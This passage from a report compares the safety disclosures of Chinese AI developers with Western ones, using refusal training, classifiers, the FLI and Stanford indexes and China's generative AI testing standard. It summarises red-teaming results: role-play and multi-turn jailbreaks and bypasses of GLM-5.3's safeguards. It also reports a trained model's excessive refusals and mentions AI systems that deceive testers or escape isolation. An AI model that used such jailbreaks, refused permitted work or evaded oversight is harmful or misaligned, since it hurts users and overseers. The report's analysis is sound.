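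Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifier sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Deployers can choose how strictly to treat controversial material, so a children's app can block it and a research tool can allow it. The harm categories include violence, self-harm, personal data and politically sensitive topics, the last of which a deployer outside China may not want to block. Alibaba published benchmark scores that compare Qwen3Guard with other guard models.

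Those results apply only to Qwen3Guard, a separate download like Meta's Llama Guard. Alibaba's report on the classifiers also describes a way to move some of their effect into a main model's weights. The researchers used Qwen3Guard as a judge while training a small Qwen3 model. When they rewarded only safe answers, the model tended to refuse too much, so they also rewarded helpfulness. Alibaba therefore has a workable method, but the experiment isn't evidence that it trained its flagship models this way.

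The Future of Life Institute describes a "two-layered safety strategy" at Alibaba, in which the Qwen team is responsible for model-level safety and Alibaba's security team provides the other layer. This division makes sense for a cloud company that sells hosted models, but people who download a model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B presumably benefit only from the Qwen team's work.

The Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning acting against the intentions of their developers or users. But it found no published safety framework or governance structure.

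### Z.ai

In its August 2025 report on GLM-4.5, Z.ai said the model scored about 90% on SafetyBench, level with Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model can recognise the safer answer. A model that can do this may still help with a dangerous request.

Safety was less prominent at the launch of the next generation. *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) opens with results from eight benchmarks of reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, none of which tests refusals.

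Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which has 34 questions on whistleblowing, external testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The Institute called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted some useful preparation for incidents and for risks from internal use. However, it found no published framework and criticised Z.ai for leaving the most serious long-term risks to government guidance, an approach it described as "complete passivity".

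On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted more time to test it and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, the company limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

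Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights, as eWeek reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

Z.ai also described three protections: a system that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (summarised by ChinaTechNews in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the training is built into the model's weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

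The weights came out on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, put the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB. An ordinary home computer can't meet that requirement, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could.

The licence permits local use, further training and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service to others. The Chinese news site Phoenix reported these terms in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The review could improve safeguards at a few very large cloud providers, but it does nothing about attackers who run the model themselves, the users the delay was supposed to protect against.

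Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives fairly detailed evidence of what the model can do. Under "Emergent Cyber Capability", Z.ai says the model's cyber skills developed faster than the company expected. It reports scores on three tests for GLM-5.3, the previous model and Fable 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
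| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Fable 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into working attacks. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 was largest at this second, more dangerous stage. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base, so all of the gain came from the training that Z.ai did afterwards.

Accounts differ on how much this should have surprised Z.ai. KrASIA reports that the company did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model and that the skills appeared as it expanded training on long software tasks. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both may be true, since Z.ai could have trained the model to find flaws and then discovered that it had also become better at using them in attacks. Even then, Z.ai would have had some reason to expect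 that improvement.

The model card has no figures on the safeguards, such as a refusal rate or jailbreak result, and no findings from the extra two weeks of tests. Z.ai also didn't publish a threshold score that would have made it withhold the weights for longer. Its capability results are therefore at the third level of adoption, while its claims about refusals and filters are at the first.

### Moonshot

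Moonshot's July 2025 *Kimi K2* report explains refusal training more clearly than most Chinese reports do. Staff wrote starting prompts on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and an attacking model disguised them as role play, fiction or academic discussion. The model under training then answered, and a third model judged whether the attack had worked. This method is close to the automated jailbreak training that OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra more than a year later.

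The company also published results from Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, comparing K2 with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and a Qwen3 model. It reported pass rates for several styles of attack in each of five areas of harm. K2 refused nearly all plain requests for harmful content but did much worse when the attacker worked up to the request over several messages. xAI's later test for Grok 4.1 used only single requests, so it could not have detected this kind of weakness.

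These results describe the weights themselves, so they apply to a downloaded copy until someone modifies it. They are less informative about severe harm, because Moonshot measured whether K2 would comply with a harmful request but not how much K2 would help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

Kimi K3 scored 80.0% on CyberGym in Z.ai's comparison, above GLM-5.2's 77.2%. In late October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence. Any change Moonshot made that autumn would not affect the copies of K3 that people had already downloaded since July.

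### ByteDance and the other developers

In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under the former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. The department grew out of a global data team, and most of the work that TechNode described in *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) involves finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Such a team might filter out hazardous material, but TechNode's description doesn't mention it.

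In October, Seed, ByteDance's AI research laboratory, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin, who reports to the head of Seed, will lead the department, which will take in the existing Responsible AI team and some staff from the chat team, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The Shanghai newspaper The Paper called it the first department of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

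The new unit's planned work covers most of the seven practices. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* lists model specifications, safety tests, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring, with particular attention to agents and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the internal email behind these reports, ByteDance will "continue" to invest in these areas, which suggests that some of the work already existed. ByteDance also wants to work with outside evaluators.

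AsiaOne reported in *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) that Seed had begun recruiting ten researchers for the department and promised it computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models. Ten people would be a small addition at a large Western laboratory, but they could make a real difference in China if CMLKevin and Sun are right that the main developers there each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Their estimate is rough, and they have an interest in pointing out a shortage because they run a Chinese AI safety community and hope to supply the laboratories with staff.

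The department has so far only stated what it intends to do. Its plans could lead to strong protection for Doubao, because ByteDance keeps most of its models closed. A behaviour specification, a set of test results or a named outside evaluator would be the first evidence of that protection.

MiniMax's January 2025 report on its MiniMax-01 models describes part of its method. The company scored answers during training for harmlessness, correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. It based the harmlessness criteria on Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model judges answers against written principles. This training affects the model's weights. StepFun's 2025 report on Step-3 is mainly about making a large model cheap to run. Tencent and Baidu have both signed the Chinese industry's safety commitments, which are promises about process and contain no results for particular models.

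### The industry commitments of 2024 and 2025

The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed body, published safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Zhang and colleagues quote the main promises, which are to assess safety before making a model or service public, to keep testing it afterwards, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and to set up a process for dealing with vulnerabilities and other risks.

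Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) find in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that these promises closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. One important difference is that companies signing the Seoul commitments agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk and say what they will do if a model approaches them. A company could keep all the Chinese promises that Zhang and colleagues quote without deciding which test result would stop a release.

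A revised version came out under the China AI Safety and Development Association in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The association is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. The new text includes a call for companies to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed the revised version.

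DeepSeek did not sign the second round of commitments, and Elmgren and colleagues describe its absence as conspicuous. A reader commenting on their article says that the supposed second round was only the Alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the first round. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the account by Zhang and colleagues, who say that five new companies signed. The second could well be right, and if so, DeepSeek's missing signature is weak evidence that it no longer accepts the 2024 commitments.

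Signatories have since published useful material, including DeepSeek's safety results for R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. It is hard to credit the commitments for this, because Moonshot and Meta published similar material under other arrangements or none. Companies can also test in private under the commitments, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

Some Chinese companies also made the stronger promise to publish a safety framework. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was one of the original 16 signatories in Seoul. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though they described compliance elsewhere as patchy too. The Future of Life Institute was still asking Z.ai for a framework in July 2026.

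### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

The nearest Chinese counterpart to a company safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit research institute, published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework covers risks including cyber attacks, biological threats and loss of control, and is meant as an example for developers to adopt.

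The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework's benchmarks for measuring this include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge. Under the framework, developers should also predict a model's capabilities before training it and keep monitoring it after release.

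This is the same if-then structure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use. A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has crossed a red line, though, because a model may answer questions well without being able to help someone with the practical work of making a weapon. The Western companies have a similar problem, as Anthropic's mixed results for Mythos 5.2 showed.

The two organisations also applied their method to Chinese and foreign models. In the first round, in July 2025, they found that no model had crossed a red line. They placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and could not rule out a yellow rating for most models on biological and chemical risks. They ran part of this work on Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute.

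There is no public sign that any company in this section has adopted the framework. The Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found none. Z.ai did extra tests and added controls for GLM-5.3 in response to a worrying capability, which resembles the yellow-line procedure, but it didn't say it was applying the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory can classify another developer's model as risky, but it can't delay that model's release.

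### The seven practices compared

The table follows the same rules as the one for Western developers, so a dash means the practice was not assessed. The new label "planned" means the company has announced the work but has not published it.

| Developer | Refusal training | Behaviour specification | Hazardous-data filtering | Classifiers | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing | Safety framework |
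|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | results for R1 | – | – | results for R1 on its own service | reported but unpublished | – | not found |
| Alibaba | explains, for a small test model | – | says | results; add-on for open models | – | – | not found |
| Z.ai | says | – | – | says, for its own service | results for cyber skills | – | not found |
| Moonshot | results for K2 | – | – | – | – | – | not found |
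| ByteDance | planned | planned | – | planned | planned | planned | not found |
| MiniMax | explains | – | – | – | – | – | not found |
| Tencent, Baidu, StepFun | – | – | – | – | – | – | not found |

The best-documented results are for a DeepSeek model from January 2025 and a Moonshot model from July 2025. Both companies have since released much more capable models, and the older results don't show how well the newer ones resist misuse.

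### Is Chinese practice converging with Western practice?

Chinese developers use many of the same safety techniques as Western laboratories, and took some directly from them, as MiniMax did with Constitutional AI. Qwen3Guard does the same job as Llama Guard. The trusted-access programme for GLM-5.3 resembles the one Anthropic set up for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, which gave selected defenders a head start. ByteDance's new department has "Preparedness" in its name, as does OpenAI's safety framework.

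The timing also supports this case. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights when the model approached the cyber skills of Western models, and ByteDance said it created its new department because its own models were becoming more capable. If safety work follows capability, Chinese developers may have published little until recently because their models were less dangerous. On this view, they are following Western laboratories with a delay, and the gap in disclosure should shrink over the next year or two.

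Some of the convergence has also come from changes at Western companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. A Chinese company without such a pledge is now closer to Western practice than it would have been in 2024.

The evidence against convergence is strongest for practices that could delay a release. The clearest such delay among these developers is Z.ai's, which lasted about two weeks, and the company then released the weights without publishing what it had learned. Anthropic tested the released model and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced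 cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found a related weakness in the previous model, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help build cyber attacks as an agent.

Pressure to release quickly may be part of the reason. Based on conversations with employees, CMLKevin and Sun report that Chinese project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to capabilities work, and that companies widely see the drawbacks of slower development as too great. Western laboratories face the same pressure, but several have published a threshold and then restricted a model that reached it. A Chinese developer that finds a dangerous capability currently has no public rule of its own for deciding what to do, so outsiders cannot hold it to one.

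## Scorecards and counts of safety disclosure

Several outside groups have each compared AI developers on a single set of criteria, and their rankings don't always match. DeepSeek failed a safety index in 2026, for example, but finished in the same middle group as OpenAI and Google in a 2025 transparency index. These results are compatible because the safety index was based on how companies manage risk and the transparency index on what they disclose about their products.

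### Grades for risk management

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It chose nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection had closed.

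Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. They used system cards, research papers, benchmark scores, news reports and survey responses from five of the nine companies. The indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and current harms, which covers benchmark results, safety incidents and military use.

Seven experts in AI safety and governance then graded the companies from A to F. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and judged companies against an absolute standard, not against one another. The Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a missing independent audit as decisive while another gave more weight to the tests themselves. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.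 It used the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4 and an F is 0.

This method weights each domain equally, even though some contain four indicators and one contains ten. A company's plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities is one of four indicators for existential safety, so it can affect the overall score more than the publication of system prompts, which is one of ten for information sharing.

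| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
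| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades exaggerate some small differences. xAI failed with a score of 0.65, but 0.7 would have been a D-. The Institute lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, presumably because the score is just below the 2.3 assigned to a C+. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful with so few reviewers.

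The Institute calls inadequate safety a global problem rather than a regional one because the failing companies are from the United States, China and Europe. That is reasonable for the lowest-scoring companies, but the four highest-scoring companies are all American-owned, so region may still make a difference.

An overall grade can also hide large differences between domains. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta's D-, but an F for risk assessment. The current-harms grade depends partly on how a company's models perform on safety benchmarks that other organisations maintain, and reviewers found Alibaba's results stronger than expected. The risk-assessment grade depends on whether and how thoroughly the company looked for dangerous capabilities, and on who checked the work. Reviewers found little or nothing of substance to grade for either company.

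Meta received a low grade for current harms in large part because of its record with children, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million. xAI failed the domain after reports that people had used Grok to produce sexualised images of minors. Lawsuits and press investigations make such harms easier to document in some countries than in others, so the comparison may be too favourable to companies whose users rarely sue or whose incidents get less coverage. The Institute says its evidence on current harms probably understates their extent.

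Chinese regulation also affects the grades. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended some practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The reviewers thought these rules gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators. In the 2026 edition, the Institute says that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek failed under the same national rules as Alibaba and Z.ai. Reviewers gave Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

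The leading companies earned a C+ for risk assessment despite serious gaps. None had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Institute examined. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without the model's help, and is the most direct way to measure whether the model would help someone cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

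Reviewers varied in how they treated missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

Some of the information-sharing indicators are only loosely related to product safety, such as whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe and controllable. A company could lose credit on both even if it disclosed all its test results.

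### Safety frameworks and pledges to pause

The four companies without a published safety framework received some credit for signing joint commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. The other five had published frameworks, and reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most detailed, with defined thresholds, a named officer responsible for it and outside reviews of its risk reports. xAI's framework had some useful thresholds but named no one with the authority to act on them.

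SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, publishes its own ratings of these frameworks and updated them in July 2026. It assesses how a company identifies risks, whether the company turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, what the company does to reduce the risks, and who is responsible for the decisions. The Future of Life Institute borrowed this structure and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own reviewers did the grading. Agreement between the two organisations about a company is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

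Both organisations judge companies' written statements, which the companies can later change. The Institute found that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause near a red line regardless of what competitors did. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated from its pledge.

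One reasonable argument for these changes is that a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and someone still builds the dangerous model. But if every company makes its restraint depend on everyone else's, none has a reason to go first. The Institute's reviewers took this second view, and one said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

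By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause. The Institute points out that this would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals left open what would trigger or end a pause.

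The four companies that weakened their pledges still have the four best grades for safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-. This makes sense on an absolute scale, since a weakened framework still contains more than no framework, but it means the ranking alone can't show that the pledges were weakened. Changes in overall grades since the winter edition don't isolate the weakening either. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower grades, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs, and Meta moved up.

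The 2025 AI Agent Index, which compares individual agents instead of whole companies, found a documented safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents it covered. The sample is so small that one more documented framework would double the share. An agent's developer may also rely on another company's model, and the two companies can have different safety policies.

### Openness about the product

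*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies tell the public about their flagship models, from the data and computing power used to build them to how people use them. This is a narrower subject than safety. The index scores companies out of 100, using 100 indicators that each specify what a company must disclose to satisfy it.

The Stanford team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of these did not submit a report, so the team relied on its own searches to score them. AI agents helped with the searches, but people reviewed everything the agents found.

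The average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The fall from 58 to 40 is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy because the index changed between the two editions. Wan and colleagues substantially revised the indicators, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. In 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report, and many of those companies revealed new information in the process. In 2025 they also scored companies that had not cooperated, and xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba entered the index for the first time.

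Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but it did not do so in 2025. The falls also varied too much in size for the new indicators to explain the whole decline. Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped submitting reports, yet Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its score and Anthropic lost very little.

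Developers with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than those with closed ones. The group figures that Wan and colleagues published imply an average of about 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the other eight companies. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for most of the difference. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30 and finished in the bottom half of the index. Anyone can download their models, but nobody can tell from the weights what data the companies used or how people use the models.

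Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs in the first three places, perhaps because business customers ask for this kind of documentation before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. They are the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and corresponded more with the researchers tended to do better.

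A high score is only limited evidence of safety. A company can gain points by describing its energy use or data labour, neither of which affects whether its model refuses to help with a weapon. The findings about published tests are more relevant. Most companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap matters for safety benchmarks too, because a model that has already seen the questions may refuse them reliably and still answer new ones that are just as harmful.

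### Test results, release by release

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results for each of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models. Nine of these, or 1.1% of all 857, had a result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though their developers could have tested them privately. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the main figures from a Reuters report.

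According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, SemiAnalysis counted only specific published results for a particular version of a model. The results could concern harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Under this rule, the cyber scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 count, but its statement that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks does not.

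Another 16 releases had results that came out after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349, according to Antipov. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 is one example of late publication. The remaining six of the 31 may have had unclear publication dates. A further 13 releases are in neither the 31 nor the 813, perhaps because their developers published something about safety that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to one version.

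Even the nine results published on time varied in what they covered. Only four described behavioural safety, meaning how the model responds to people. Only three documents included tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of that kind.

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies' 857 releases average one per company about every three weeks for almost six years, so the total must include many smaller variants. Alibaba's Qwen family has a particularly large effect on the count because Alibaba publishes its models in many sizes and versions. Its Qwen3Guard classifier alone could count as six releases. If Alibaba published a safety result only for the largest model in a family, a count of every variant would record one release with a result and several without.

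Counting model families might therefore produce a higher percentage, although it could produce a lower one for a company that tests every size. The total also includes models from 2021 and 2022, when systems were much weaker and there was less reason to expect published safety tests.

These choices probably make the headline figure look somewhat worse than the record for important recent models, but they don't fully account for it. Antipov reports that 93% of reasoning models, which are improving faster than other types, had no published results. The remaining 7% is about twice the rate for all releases, but still very low.

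There seems to be no comparable count of Western releases, so the 3.6% doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse by any particular factor. A Western count would also include late results, such as those for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To be fair, it would have to cover every size of Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite as well as the flagship models with long system cards. The Future of Life Institute's grades for risk assessment suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would do far better than the Chinese companies, but they don't suggest the same for Mistral.

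### Where the rankings disagree

The table covers the eight companies that appear in both the safety index and the transparency index, plus Z.ai and IBM, which each appear in only one. It gives their safety index scores and transparency index groups. In the transparency index, the top group averaged 78 out of 100, the middle group 36 and the bottom group 15.

| Company | Future of Life Institute score, 2026 | Group in Wan and colleagues' index, 2025 |
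|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | middle |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 2.01 | middle |
| Meta | 1.32 | middle |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | middle |
| xAI | 0.65 | bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | middle |
| Mistral | 0.33 | bottom |
| IBM | not graded | top |

Both indexes rank xAI and Mistral near the bottom and Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, plus some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions concerned bug bounties for AI flaws and policies on how long the company keeps data.

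DeepSeek's results differ most between the scorecards. Its technical reports explain how it builds its models, which earns it points in the transparency index even if the reports contain little about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute also grades information sharing, but on system prompts, behaviour specifications, incident reports and support for regulation. It gave DeepSeek a D- in that domain, slightly below xAI's D, although xAI finished well behind DeepSeek in the transparency index. Both results are reasonable because the two scorecards measure different kinds of openness.

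Meta lost almost half its transparency score between 2024 and 2025, then climbed from sixth to fourth place in the safety index. Timing explains part of this difference, since Wan and colleagues scored Meta before it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The two measures can also diverge at a single moment, because Meta could describe its risks and tests more fully, as the Institute's reviewers found, while revealing less about its training data and computing power.

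The safety index has no score to compare with IBM's 95, because the Institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models. These two studies therefore do not show whether IBM manages severe risks better than Anthropic does. IBM's record does show that a company can disclose far more about its data and computing than the leading laboratories do and still sell its models.

SemiAnalysis counts a release if a matching result exists, even if the result is bad or the company didn't act on it. The count therefore doesn't measure the quality of risk management or openness in general. Z.ai's cyber scores for GLM-5.3 qualify, but the Institute's reviewers would also want to know what score would have stopped the release and who could have stopped it. They could not have considered GLM-5.3, because it came out after the period their evidence covered.

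Chinese rules help explain why the same companies can earn credit from the Institute's reviewers but have almost nothing in SemiAnalysis's count. Antipov reports that these rules mainly cover applications, content and the behaviour of agents. They do not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a new safety framework that mentions AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from isolated environments, but it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. A company can therefore comply with Chinese rules on labelling and incident reporting, and get some credit for doing so, without publishing any test results for a new model.

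## What missing disclosure does and does not show

Companies control most of what outsiders know about their safety work, so it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice in any count or grade. The Future of Life Institute chose its indicators with this limit in mind. For example, it doesn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

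The Institute also emailed a survey to the nine companies in its index on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI, which had taken part in earlier editions, was among the four that did not. Four of the six Western companies and one of the three Chinese companies replied, but one more Chinese reply would have made the two response rates equal.

The five companies that answered also have the five highest overall scores, averaging 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the other four. Some companies with weak practices may choose not to answer. But answering can itself raise a company's score, and the answers supply evidence for other indicators, such as whistleblowing policies and outside testing. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

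Some developers certainly run tests without publishing them. DeepSeek has done so, and so has Z.ai, which spent two weeks on extra tests of GLM-5.3. Z.ai worked with vetted outside security partners on those tests, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Western developers also keep some outside assessment work private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually give assessors confidential access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Brundage and colleagues also reported in January 2026 that they knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before deployment. Such testing may have taken place without their knowledge, and their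 report came seven months before Z.ai's work with its partners. Chinese authorities also run their own tests as part of the country's approval process.

### What Chinese services have to test before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since August 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, Article 17 says that a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must register its model and pass a security assessment before release.

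The detailed tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November. It is a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding in itself, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration process. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it.

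The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the state and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Providers build three banks of questions and test the model on random samples from them.

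| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The third question bank prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. It includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. Providers must update all three banks at least once a month.

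Before collecting training data from a source, the provider tests a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

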